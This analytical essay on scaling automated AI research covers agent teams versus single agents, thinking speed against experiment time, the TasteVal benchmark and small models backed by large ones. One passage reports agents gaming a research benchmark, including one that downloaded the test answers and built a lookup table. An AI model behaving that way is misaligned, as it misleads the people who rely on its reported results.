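These results probably overstate how much teamwork would hurt AI researchers' performance. Each trial used about 4,800 tokens, which one copy writing 50 tokens per second would produce in under two minutes. When several agents split so few tokens, each uses much of its share on messages. Researchers who work for days could use a far smaller share of their tokens on messages. As Emadi points out, a decline with more agents applies to one way of organizing them, and performance might still improve with other ways.

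*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in three families of models, one agent matched or beat teams with the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require chaining several facts together. Its explanation is that agents can lose information whenever they pass on a finding, while a single agent keeps everything in one context.

Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, used tasks closer to research, in which agents repeatedly change a program and get a score. They gave the same total budget to one agent, to four separate agents, and to a team of four that could see one another's solutions. Three times during each run, the team discarded its history except the best solution. All agents used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The table gives average scores over three runs.

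| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Team of four that forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest (thousands of points) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Speeding up a program for a simulated chip (cycles, lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Optimization puzzle (points) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Training a small language model (loss, lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

On three tasks, four agents with a quarter of the budget each beat one agent with all of it, which again suggests a λ above 1. Tan and colleagues found that an agent reasons less and makes smaller changes as its history grows. In the programming contest, the lone agent was changing only a few lines at a time by the fourth dollar of its budget. Four agents each have a shorter history, which accounts for part of their advantage.

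A lone agent can get some of the same benefit by forgetting everything except its best solution. After its contest score had stalled, the agent improved by 1.6 percent when it carried on with its full history and by 4.5 percent, at about half the cost, when it kept only its best solution. The team's corresponding gains were 1.4 and 9.2 percent. A laboratory that compares one fast copy with several slow ones should therefore let the fast copy forget too, or it will underestimate the benefit of speed.

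The task in the last row is the closest to a laboratory's own work. Agents try to improve nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's program for training a small language model, using five-minute training runs. Four separate agents did no better than one. This would fit a λ of 1 if both setups were still improving, but if both had reached a plateau, the result is not evidence about λ.

### Larger groups

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports results for up to 100 agents running Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model. When the agents worked separately, 20 achieved between 60 and 94 percent of the gain that about 100 achieved, depending on the task. If the gain follows a power law over that range, λ is between 0.04 and 0.32.

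Agents working in teams kept improving for longer. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra one raised the score by 1.27 percent in teams and 0.64 percent when working separately. With 100 agents, the best arrangement was several teams of intermediate size, rather than a single team of 100 or 100 separate agents. Teams of ten running a small model also overtook agents running the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol at equal cost. The small model's cost was based on GPU time and Sol's on token prices, so part of the teams' advantage may come from OpenAI's profit margin.

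Three more experiments allow a rough estimate of λ. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), agents learn to program a robot to make toast. Two Codex agents, each with its own environment, took 9.2 hours to match the score that one agent reached in 14.2. Four Claude Code agents scored 92.2 in 4.9 hours, while a lone agent with a larger budget scored 63.3 in 13.7. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), ten agents with different specialties completed 8 times as many training trials per hour as one agent, and ten generic agents completed 7.4 times as many. In *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), a team's time per nanochat experiment fell by a factor of 1.52 with two GPUs and 2.18 with four.

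| What grew | What the experiment measured | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|
| Separate Qwen agents, 20 to 100 | gain in best score | 0.04–0.32 |
| GPUs for one team, 1 to 4 | time per experiment | 0.56 |
| Codex agents with robots, 1 to 2 | time to the same score | 0.63 |
| Claude Code agents with robots, 1 to 4 | time to a higher score | at least 0.74 |
| Generic agents, 1 to 10 | trials per hour | 0.87 |
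| Specialist agents, 1 to 10 | trials per hour | 0.90 |

The number of trials grows almost in proportion to the number of agents, but the best result improves much more slowly. Laboratories want better results, so the high values in the last two rows are the least useful to them. The second row shows the return on experiment compute. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall there to the agents' reasoning, which extra GPUs don't speed up.

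Even the number of trials can stop growing as agents are added. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system that ran more than a thousand agent sessions at once. Early on, about five requests were waiting for each GPU, although the GPUs were only about 13 percent busy, because agents reserved GPUs while their programs were still compiling and starting up. After the developers fixed this and made several other changes, the system evaluated 3.6 times as many candidates per hour on the same GPUs. Adding agents instead would probably have lengthened the queue, though the developers didn't test this.

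### Repeated ideas

Kim and colleagues measured overlap between agents and found redundancy rates from 0.41 for teams with a coordinator to 0.50 for teams that debate. Their paper defines the rate both as the similarity of the agents' outputs and as the fraction of subtasks that more than one agent performed. Under the second definition, agents repeated nearly half of the subtasks even in these small teams. The paper gives one rate for each kind of team, so it doesn't show whether overlap grows with team size.

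Gao and colleagues compared agents that work separately, unable to see what others have tried, with their full system of nine agents that propose experiments, criticize one another's proposals and keep a shared record of failures. On nanochat, with the same experiment compute, the full system reached a loss of 0.9777 and the separate agents reached 0.9833. On a biology task about communication between cells, the full system scored 0.924 and the separate agents scored 0.435.

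A lone agent also repeats itself. Starting from a version of nanochat that the team had already improved, the team found seven more improvements in 93 experiments, while the lone agent found none in 100. The lone agent kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values, and never proposed the change that the team found first. The team used more tokens, so the comparison doesn't give a value for λ, but it shows that more thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed. Starting from the original nanochat, the team needed 34 experiments to reach a given loss, and the lone agent needed 65.

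Sharing everything can make agents too similar. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared three ways of organizing agents that speed up GPU programs. Agents that shared their experience and had specialized roles produced programs that ran in 1.9 to 27.5 percent less time than those from separate agents, and 1.3 to 33.9 percent less time than those from agents that shared experience without having roles. Because the second range reaches higher than the first, sharing without roles must have been worse than not sharing in at least one case.

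### Why a clear score flatters parallel work

In nearly all of these experiments, a program scores each attempt reliably and with little compute. An extra agent can raise the best score but can't lower it, because failed attempts don't count. In an AI lab, identifying the best attempt can itself take a lot of experiment compute.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured the effect of reliable scoring by letting the eight agents report their own scores instead. The system reached the 56.8th percentile after 24 hours, the same as one agent with reliable scoring, and had made no further progress by 72 hours. In one example, a programming error made the score appear perfect whatever the solution predicted. A search that relied on this score would never replace that solution with a better one.

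More attempts also give agents more chances to find a shortcut. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their system on 20 machine-learning research tasks, it beat the best published result on 11. They checked the code by hand and found that five of these successes relied on leaked test data or other unfair advantages. In one, an agent had downloaded the test answers and built a lookup table. They also warn that winning solutions to many Kaggle competitions are public, so a longer search may only make a model more likely to recall one.

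The experiments could also understate the value of parallel work because they put every agent on one problem. Results in a competition or a five-minute training run can improve only so much, and a hundred agents may reach that limit. A laboratory with 10,000 copies could assign ten to each of 1,000 problems, and each group would lose only as much efficiency as a team of ten does. The gain from another 10,000 copies would then depend on whether the laboratory has another 1,000 equally valuable problems.

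## Thinking speed and the time experiments take

How much an AI researcher gains from faster tokens depends on how its time divides between thinking and waiting for experiments.

A *research cycle* is one round of thinking, running an experiment and reading its result. The *thinking share* φ is the fraction of a cycle that a copy spends thinking when it runs at standard speed. If a standard cycle takes one unit of time, a copy that thinks s times as fast needs

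cycle time = φ/s + (1 − φ)

and completes 1 / (φ/s + 1 − φ) times as many cycles.

Suppose a copy thinks for 8 hours and then runs an experiment for 16, so φ, the fraction of the cycle spent thinking, is one third. At 30 times the speed, the thinking takes 16 minutes, and the cycle shortens from 24 hours to about 16.3. The copy completes only 1.48 times as many cycles in the same time. However fast it thinks, each cycle still takes at least 16 hours, so its speedup cannot exceed 1.5, or 1/(1 − φ) in general.

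| Thinking share φ | 2× speed | 5× speed | 30× speed | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05× | 1.09× | 1.11× | 1.11× |
| 1/3 | 1.20× | 1.36× | 1.48× | 1.5× |
| 0.5 | 1.33× | 1.67× | 1.94× | 2× |
| 0.9 | 1.8× | 3.6× | 7.7× | 10× |
| 0.99 | 2.0× | 4.8× | 23× | 100× |

Computer designers know this formula as Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup of a program when only part of it runs faster. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) applies it to science as a whole. If AI made 40 percent of the work 90 times as fast, the work overall would go only about 65 percent faster. He calls the calculation simplistic, partly because it assumes that the bottlenecks stay the same.

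The value of φ for AI research is unknown. Cerebras's test of GPT-5.6 Sol on professional tasks implies a φ of about 0.88, but those tasks are mostly office work. A value based on human researchers' schedules would be too high for copies that, even at standard speed, already think faster than people. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, say there is a lack of direct evidence about how much slow processes would hold back automated research.

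### Why more chips don't remove the wait

The second term of the formula is the time an experiment takes from start to finish, which is different from the compute it uses. An experiment that uses 16 GPU-hours may run for 16 hours on one GPU or for two hours on eight. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that submitted about 150 jobs over ten weeks and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. That is an average of 16 GPU-hours per job, but it doesn't show how long the agent waited for each one.

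Spreading an experiment over more chips shortens it only up to a point. Each step of a training run starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so the steps have to run in order. Suppose a run takes 16 hours on one chip, with 57,600 steps of one second each. Each step has 0.9 seconds of arithmetic that chips can share and a fixed delay of 0.1 seconds. On eight chips, a step takes about 0.21 seconds and the run takes 3.4 hours, but it uses 27 chip-hours instead of 16. The fixed delays add up to 1.6 hours, so the run can't be shorter than that on any number of chips.

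Trammell calls this property of experiments their *serial depth*. Chan and colleagues list slow processes and a shortage of experiment compute as separate obstacles.

The slowest process is probably training a new leading model, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. If a team thinks for one week before a 13-week training run, even instant thinking would shorten the cycle only from 14 weeks to 13. A laboratory might avoid some of these runs by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by finding methods that need less training to reach a given ability. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far either approach can go.

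### Five researchers' estimates

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of each employee, with the same skills but 30 times the thinking speed. In this scenario, the copies' inference compute was added to the company's normal compute, which kept growing at its recent rate.

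If research consisted only of thinking, the extra speed alone would make it 30 times as fast. None of the five expected an overall speedup of more than 20 times.

| Researcher | Speedup of one project | Speedup of overall progress | Gain from better-designed experiments | Gain from smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.5–3× | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 2–10× | 3.3× | less than 1.5–2× | more than 1.5–2× |
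| 3 | 8–11×, possibly much more | 20× | 2–4× | 10× |
| 4 | 10× | 2.5–10× | 2–5× | "massively" |
| 5 | no estimate | 3–10× | 10–15% | 15–20% |

The ranges for overall progress come mostly from different time horizons. The fourth researcher expected three years of progress to take under four months, but ten years of progress to take three or four years. The first researcher instead expected a larger speedup over 30 years than over three. Forethought summarizes the overall estimates as a speedup of 2 to 20 times, which leaves out the first researcher's lowest figure.

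If the extra speed were the only cause, a twofold speedup would imply a φ of about 0.52 and a 20-fold speedup a φ of about 0.98. Both values are probably too high, because the researchers also counted the effects of extra copies, better experiments and copies working without breaks.

Most of the five researchers named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said that experiments at their company already had to queue for compute, so more thinking wouldn't speed things up enormously. The researchers disagreed mainly about how far more thinking could substitute for experiments. The third and fourth expected large gains from better design and smaller runs, whereas the first and fifth expected gains of no more than 20 percent from either. One argued that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and that with abundant thinking, researchers would find more of those.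 Another replied in effect that people already choose experiments well, and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could choose.

They also disagreed about how much avoiding every bug would help. Two of the researchers put the gain at two to five times, if bugs include experiments that turn out to have addressed the wrong question. The fifth put it at 5 percent.

Five people can't represent the field, and the interviewers found them through their own professional contacts. Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The scenario changed the number of copies and their speed together, so the answers don't show their separate effects. Because inference compute was free, nobody had to consider whether the 30-fold speed was worth the compute it would use. The interviews are most useful as evidence that people who run large experiments expect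 the time those experiments take to offset most of a 30-fold gain in thinking speed.

### Smaller experiments

A fast researcher gains most from making experiments shorter. In the example above, replacing the 16-hour run with a one-hour run cuts the standard copy's cycle from 24 hours to 9, and the 30-times-faster copy's from 16.3 to 1.3. The fast copy could try ten ideas at small scale and then test the best one at full size in about 29 hours, compared with 163 hours for ten full-size experiments. The interviewees said that small experiments already take more time to code than to run, so φ is high for these experiments.

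The full-size test at the end would expose an idea that only seemed to work at small scale. The more serious problem is that the small run could wrongly reject a good idea, which would then never reach the full-size test. One interviewee gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-2.

Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the most important advances have been those that need scale. He and colleagues at the University of Chicago reviewed the history of language models and tested several improvements on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three improvements that help at any scale together gave the same benefit as 3.5 times the compute. Advances that need scale, above all the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, gave the same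 benefit as 10 to 50 times the compute or more. Josephson estimates that such advances account for perhaps 99 percent of the total gain. But he tested only one small model and relied on published accounts for the effects at large scale.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so researchers have been able to run fewer and fewer experiments close to that size. If progress depended on such experiments, it should have slowed over the past ten years. Josephson replies that even a laboratory's "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which may be enough to reveal an effect that depends on scale.

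A comment on the LessWrong forum's copy of Josephson's article, *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, goes further, saying that researchers originally found the transformer, mixture-of-experts models and *multi-query attention*, a way of shrinking the KV cache, with experiments that would take about an hour on one H100. According to the comment, what matters is whether small experiments can identify ideas that will work at scale, even if the benefit is smaller there.

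Multi-query attention gives some support to both sides. Researchers invented it in 2019 using tests on small models, but by Josephson's account its benefits weren't apparent until models grew large enough for memory to become a problem. A researcher who understood why it saved memory could have worked out its value without a large run, so fast thinkers may be better than past experience suggests at choosing which small results to trust. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, and note that researchers can already extrapolate some trends from very small runs.

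### Running several at once and stopping early

A fast copy can also start other experiments while it waits. At 30 times the speed, it prepares an experiment in 16 minutes, so it could prepare 60 more during a 16-hour run. But 60 experiments take 60 times the compute of one, and the copy has to design them all before seeing any of their results. Thirty standard copies could prepare the same 60 experiments in the same 16 hours. Speed is an advantage only once the results arrive and the next round has to build on them. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) warns that a laboratory could use millions of agent-hours and still make little progress if its experiments can't keep up with the output.

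Stopping bad runs early saves time and compute. If half of the 16-hour experiments show clear signs of failure after a quarter of their time, and the copy stops them then, the average run takes 10 hours and the fast copy's cycle falls from 16.3 hours to 10.3. A fast copy can do this well because it can check a run's progress continually. But a run stopped after a quarter of its steps is in effect a smaller experiment, with the same risk of rejecting a method that only shows its benefit late in training. Random variation between runs can also make a good method look bad at first.

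### More thought for each experiment

A copy can also run fewer experiments by spending more tokens on each one. It can do much of this thinking while the previous experiment runs, which the formula for the research cycle doesn't account for. If 6 of the 8 hours of thinking in the example could overlap with the run, a cycle would take 18 hours at standard speed and 16.1 hours at thirty times that speed. A copy that uses its waiting time well therefore gains less from speed, though it wastes some of the thinking if the result is a surprise.

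One of Forethought's interviewees doubted that near-optimal experiments would be much better than those competent researchers already design. For current agents, better design seems to matter more than faster hardware. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested agents using OpenAI's Codex on eight research problems, giving them eight H100s in place of slower A6000 GPUs. An automated reviewer's average score for their papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper concludes that the agents were limited by their ability to design experiments. The scores are a rough measure, because the automated reviewers were more generous than human ones.

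### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much experiment compute better thinking can save. The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, including choosing training text, fine-tuning models and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret but published another that they didn't use. That task is to choose 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, to train a small model that predicts text well in all nine.

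The model under test acts as the researcher. It describes each experiment, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The researcher can use one H100 for 40 hours within a limit of 120 hours of elapsed time, and it can run only one experiment at a time. It has no token limit.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same second agent and budgets. The best human attempt at each task is the baseline. A model's *compute multiplier* is the GPU time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the GPU time the model needed. This is the final score of whichever attempt did worse. If an expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours of GPU time and a model first reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 2. The overall multiplier is an average over repeated attempts and tasks.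 Most models are compared with the expert indirectly, through intermediate models closer to their own level.

A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same hardware, but not necessarily in the same time on half the hardware, because extra GPUs don't add rounds of learning. Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

The benchmark also gives a rough idea of φ. The median attempt by a model took 48 hours, and nearly all attempts used up their 40 hours of GPU time. In a typical attempt, the GPU was therefore idle for about 8 hours, a sixth of the time, while the researcher thought or the second agent wrote code. Without these delays, the attempt would have finished only 1.2 times as fast.

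Jaffe and Sherburn ran Claude Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort, with higher levels using more tokens, to see how much extra thinking helps.

| Effort | Compute multiplier | 95 percent interval | Final score (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.58 | 0.39–0.93 | 0.92 |
| Medium | 0.97 | 0.58–1.81 | 1.07 |
| Maximum | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |

Going from low to maximum effort made each GPU-hour worth about 2.2 times as much but raised the final score by only about a fifth, so the extra thought mainly helped the model reach a good result sooner.

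They then created a variant in which the model can't go idle until it has written 200,000 tokens or its current experiment has finished. On six of the tasks, this variant was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the ordinary model at maximum effort, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true gain could be zero. The variant often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing a result, listed conditions for stopping a run and searched the literature more widely. It also cancelled 3.4 experiments per attempt, compared with 1.25 for the ordinary model and 5.4 for the human experts.

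None of this required fast token generation. At 50 tokens per second, a copy writes 200,000 tokens in 67 minutes, while an average experiment in this variant took about 105 minutes of GPU time. When experiments are that long, a laboratory can have its copies think more at standard speed without lengthening the cycle.

The extra thinking raised the total cost of an attempt by 53 percent. Jaffe and Sherburn report that an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including $100 for the GPU, and that the variant cost 42 percent more than Opus 5.5. If the same average holds for the six tasks, the extra thinking cost about $140. A gain of 1.38 times would let the model reach the same score with 29 GPU-hours instead of 40, saving about $28. Extra thinking therefore costs about five times as much as it saves when each experiment uses a single H100. If each experiment used eight H100s and the gain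 were the same, extra thinking would save about $220 and be worth buying. A laboratory that can't get more experiment compute at any price would have a stronger reason to buy extra thinking.

Thinking saves the most compute when it makes an experiment unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models can predict results by asking them to use earlier attempts to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. They measured errors relative to the typical change between one experiment's score and the next. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation alone would produce about 0.21. The best models' average error was about halfway between these two figures, so models still need to run most experiments whose results they care about.

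TasteVal probably overstates the value of thinking in some ways. Scoring is quick and reliable, experiments need only one GPU, and the model doesn't have to choose which problem to work on. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component. When they withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Opus 5.0 at maximum effort fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. They didn't compare effort levels without the scoring method, so extra thinking could be worth more or less to researchers who have to devise their own measure of success, as those in a laboratory usually do.

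## Teams that mix large and small models

In TasteVal, one model designed the experiments while a second wrote and ran the code. A laboratory could also divide work by model size, giving routine problems to many copies of a small model and hard ones to a few copies of a large model. Economists have studied this division of work among people, and their formulas apply to AI with a few changes.

### Knowledge hierarchies

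In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, Garicano (2000) shows that when it is hard to find out who can solve a given problem, production workers should learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the others to specialists. This arrangement, called a *knowledge hierarchy*, keeps easy questions away from the people whose time is most valuable.

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *The Knowledge Economy at the Turn of the Twentieth Century*, reduce the theory to two levels of skill, so it closely matches a small model backed by a large one. An agent with skill q can solve a fraction q of all problems, and a more skilled agent can solve all of those and some harder ones. Each worker takes one problem per period. If the worker fails to solve it, a helper spends a fraction h of a period on it.

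A helper with n workers of skill q_l receives n·(1 − q_l) questions per period, which take up n·h·(1 − q_l) of its time. The helper is fully occupied when this equals one, so

n = 1 / (h · (1 − q_l))

A helper's *span* is the number of workers it can support. If workers pass on 10 percent of their problems and each problem passed on takes the helper a fifth of a period, the span is 50.

| Share of problems passed on | h | Workers per helper |
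|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 50 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 100 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 100 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 200 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 17 |

Faster communication and better workers both widen the span. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg use the formula to explain why large companies with salaried managers appeared in the nineteenth century, when the telegraph and the railways lowered h. The Erie railroad, for example, used the telegraph to send hourly reports of its trains' locations.

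The helper could also work alone, so a team makes sense only if it solves more problems than its members would separately. A team solves n·q_h problems, where q_h is the helper's skill, and its members working alone would solve n·q_l + q_h. The team is therefore better if

h < (q_h − q_l) / (q_h · (1 − q_l))

Suppose the workers solve 90 percent of problems and the helper can solve 98 percent. The helper can then answer 80 percent of the questions it receives. If each question takes it 0.2 of a period (h = 0.2), it adds four solved problems per period, compared with about one if it worked alone. Helping remains better than working alone until h reaches about 0.82. If the workers improve to 95 percent, the helper can support 100 of them instead of 50, but only the hardest problems reach it. It can solve 60 percent of these, so it adds three solved problems per period instead of four.

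### A small model backed by a large one

Human workers aren't all taught everything because each of them would have to learn it separately. A laboratory can train a model once and run any number of copies, so the effort of training matters much less. It still has a reason to use less knowledgeable models, because small models use less compute per token.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI agents to the theory. In its main model, all AI agents have the same knowledge, so a firm never uses AI as both worker and helper, because the helper would fail on the same problems as the worker. In practice, copies of a model sometimes succeed on a second attempt. When several AI models are available, firms use a weaker one only if it needs substantially less compute than the most capable one.

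We can work out how much less. Let the large model's compute for solving a problem alone be 1. The small model uses c per attempt and passes on a share p of its problems, and the large model uses h to deal with each of these. The average cost per problem is then

cost = c + p · h

The hierarchy uses less compute than the large model alone if c is below 1 − p·h. The table includes two small models. One uses a tenth of the large model's compute per token. The other was trained with a tenth of the large model's training compute and, by the square-root relation, uses about 0.31 times as much compute per token. Both write as many tokens as the large model would. The large model either gives brief help (h = 0.2) or starts the problem again (h = 1).

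| Share passed on | c = 0.1, brief help | c = 0.1, start again | c = 0.31, brief help | c = 0.31, start again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 1.21 |

The small model saves a lot of compute if it can solve most problems itself. If it fails on nine problems out of ten and the large model has to start those again, using the small model saves no compute or even wastes some.

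For the laboratory with 1,000 chips assumed earlier, the small model runs at 50 tokens per second and the large one, which is ten times the size, runs at 25. If a question takes a fifth as many tokens as a whole problem, the large model needs 0.4 of a period to answer it, so each large copy supports 25 small ones. The large copies use a sixth of the chips. A lower speed would mean more copies of the large model are needed, but the large model's share of the compute would stay the same.

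| Team on 1,000 chips | Copies | Problems solved per period | Share of attempted problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 20,000 | 18,000 | 90% |
| Small model backed by the large one | 16,667 small, 667 large | 16,333 | 98% |
| Large model alone | 4,000 | 1,960 | 98% |

The mixed team solves more than eight times as many problems as the large model alone. But the small model alone solves the most, because the chips that run the large copies could run another 3,333 small ones instead. The mixed team gives up about 3,000 easy problems to solve 1,333 hard ones, so it is better only if a hard problem is worth at least 2.25 easy ones or the laboratory has run out of easy ones. In research, one of these conditions probably holds, because a laboratory has a limited number of routine bugs and a better training method is worth far more than fixing another bug.

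Ide and Talamàs find that restricting AI to giving advice lowers total output because some compute then sits idle. A laboratory's large copies should likewise work on their own problems when they have no questions to answer. If the large model is a mixture of experts, its copies also need enough work to fill its batches. In this example, it would take 6,400 small copies to keep 256 large copies busy with questions alone.

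People can also be the helpers. Suppose each of the 30,000 agents that Anthropic reported in August takes an hour per problem and passes 10 percent of its problems to a researcher, who spends 12 minutes on each. One researcher could then support 50 agents, so the company would need 600 researchers on duty at any time. If the agents ran 2.5 times as fast and still passed on 10 percent, it would need 1,500.

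The formula gives the largest possible span, because it leaves the helper no spare time. At that span, if questions arrive at random, a single helper's queue would grow without limit. At 80 percent load, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait four times as long as it takes to answer a question. A laboratory can largely avoid these waits by letting any large copy answer questions from any small one.

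### Recognizing failure

In these models, a worker always knows whether it has solved a problem. A language model often doesn't. Let d be the fraction of its wrong answers that the small model passes on, and f the fraction of its right answers that it passes on by mistake. If the large model can solve everything the small one can, then

final success rate = q_l + d · (q_h − q_l)

share passed on = d · (1 − q_l) + f · q_l

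The table uses success rates of 90 and 98 percent, c = 0.1 and h = 0.2.

| Wrong answers passed on | Right answers passed on | All problems passed on | Final success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10% | 98% | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0% | 5% | 94% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 10% | 14% | 94% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 20% | 27% | 97% | 0.15 |

A small model that misses half its errors asks fewer questions, so its helper appears to have a span of 100. A wide span can mean either that the workers are good or that they overlook their mistakes. Unnecessary questions affect cost less in this example because h is low. A laboratory should therefore prefer a small model that asks too often to one that asks too rarely, as long as the large model can answer briefly.

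Failure is easiest to detect when a program can test the result. In research, a model may have to notice that a result is too good to be true. A small model that trusted the faulty perfect score in AIRA2 would have had no reason to call a larger model for help.

### The cost of reading the question

The value of h depends mainly on how much the large model has to read before it can answer. It can't reuse the small model's KV cache, because the two models have different parameters, so it has to process the text from the beginning.

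According to the wiki page *Advisor strategy*, Anthropic sells a service that lets a small model consult a large one, whose replies typically contain 400 to 700 tokens of text. At Opus 4.6's standard price of $25 per million output tokens, a 550-token reply costs about 1.4 cents. Reading 96,000 tokens, the median input for coding agents, costs 48 cents at $5 per million, about 35 times as much as the reply, although any reasoning before the reply would add to the cost of writing.

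Suppose Opus could do the whole task alone for 98 cents, by reading the same text once and writing 20,000 tokens. Consulting it costs about half as much, so h is 0.5 rather than 0.2. If the small model instead sent a summary of 10,000 tokens, a consultation would cost 6.4 cents and h would fall to about 0.07. But the small model would choose what to include, and if it doesn't understand why it failed, it may leave out the detail that explains the failure. Later questions on the same task are cheaper if the provider keeps the large model's cache, because the model only has to process the new text.

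### Hard steps inside long tasks

The theory treats each problem as a separate item that is either easy or hard, but a research task has many steps. A small model that fails on 10 percent of steps has an 88 percent chance of failing at least once in a 20-step task. Passing only the failed step to the large model uses little compute, but if the large model has to take over the whole task at the first failure, it does 88 percent of these tasks. With c = 0.1, the average task then takes about 0.98 times as much compute as using the large model alone, so the hierarchy saves almost nothing.

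Errors found late are worse. If a small copy designs an experiment poorly and finds out only after a 16-hour run, asking the large model can't recover the time or the experiment compute. A laboratory might therefore want a large model to check every design, even when the small copy reports no difficulty.

Problems may also require more than one kind of knowledge. *The Turing Valley* (2024) gives each problem two dimensions of difficulty and each agent a skill level in both. An agent solves a problem alone only if it is skilled enough in both dimensions, but a team that combines its members' knowledge can solve problems that no member could solve alone. Suppose a large model has a skill of 0.9 in machine learning and 0.5 in the laboratory's own software, while a small model trained on that software has 0.4 and 0.9. If both kinds of difficulty vary evenly and independently between 0 and 1,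 the large model solves 45 percent of problems and the small one 36 percent. Working separately, they solve 61 percent between them, which rises to 81 percent if they combine their knowledge.

This is the best argument for using a specialized small model, but the advantage may be smaller in practice. Ide and Talamàs cite evidence that ChatGPT did better on several finance tasks than BloombergGPT, a model trained on financial data. A laboratory can also let the large model read the relevant code, though this raises h.

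### Choosing a model in advance

Instead of waiting for the small model to fail, a laboratory could use a *router*, a program that predicts how hard each problem is and sends it to a suitable model. (This is different from the router inside a mixture-of-experts model.) A perfect router that compared the same two models would have an average cost of

(1 − p) · c + p

Perfect routing saves p·c, the compute for the small model's failed attempts, compared with passing failures to a large model that starts again. At c = 0.1 and p = 0.1 that is only 0.01 per problem, but at c = 0.31 and p = 0.5 it is 0.155, about a fifth of the total. Routing saves most when the small model's attempts use a lot of compute and often fail. If the large model can give brief help instead of starting again, asking for help uses less compute than perfect routing whenever c + h is below 1, where h is the compute for that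 help.

Garicano's theory also suggests a reason to doubt that routers can be nearly perfect. In the theory, hierarchies exist because it is hard to tell in advance who can solve a problem. If a router could do this reliably, there would be no need to try the small model first. So routing works best for problems whose difficulty is easy to see, and even then a laboratory would probably want to let the small model ask for help when the router sends it a problem that is too hard.

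### Results with advisers

Anthropic's service closely resembles the hierarchy in the theory. A small model, the *executor*, does all the work and decides when to consult a larger *adviser*. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* explains that the adviser only guides the executor and never uses tools or writes anything for the user. Build Fast with AI's *Anthropic Advisor Strategy* (2026) reports that the service launched on 9 April with Opus 4.6 as the adviser and Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5 as the executor.

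| Executor | Benchmark | Alone | With Opus as adviser | Cost per task with adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | SWE-bench Multilingual (software bugs) | 72.1% | 74.8% | 11.9% below Sonnet alone |
| Haiku | BrowseComp (web research) | 19.7% | 41.2% | about 85% below Sonnet alone |

The adviser removed about a tenth of Sonnet's failures and reduced its cost. The theory doesn't predict the lower cost, because it assumes help only adds to what the worker already spends. Good advice probably kept Sonnet from using tokens on approaches that would have failed, which lowered c by more than the consultations added. Fewer failures and the lower cost together reduced the cost per solved task by about 15 percent.

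The gain of 2.7 points is fairly small, perhaps because Sonnet asked for advice too rarely, the advice didn't help enough, or Opus is not much better than Sonnet at these tasks. The score of Opus working alone would help separate these explanations. If it were 80 percent, for example, the adviser would have closed about a third of the gap, which corresponds to a d of 0.34 in the formula above.

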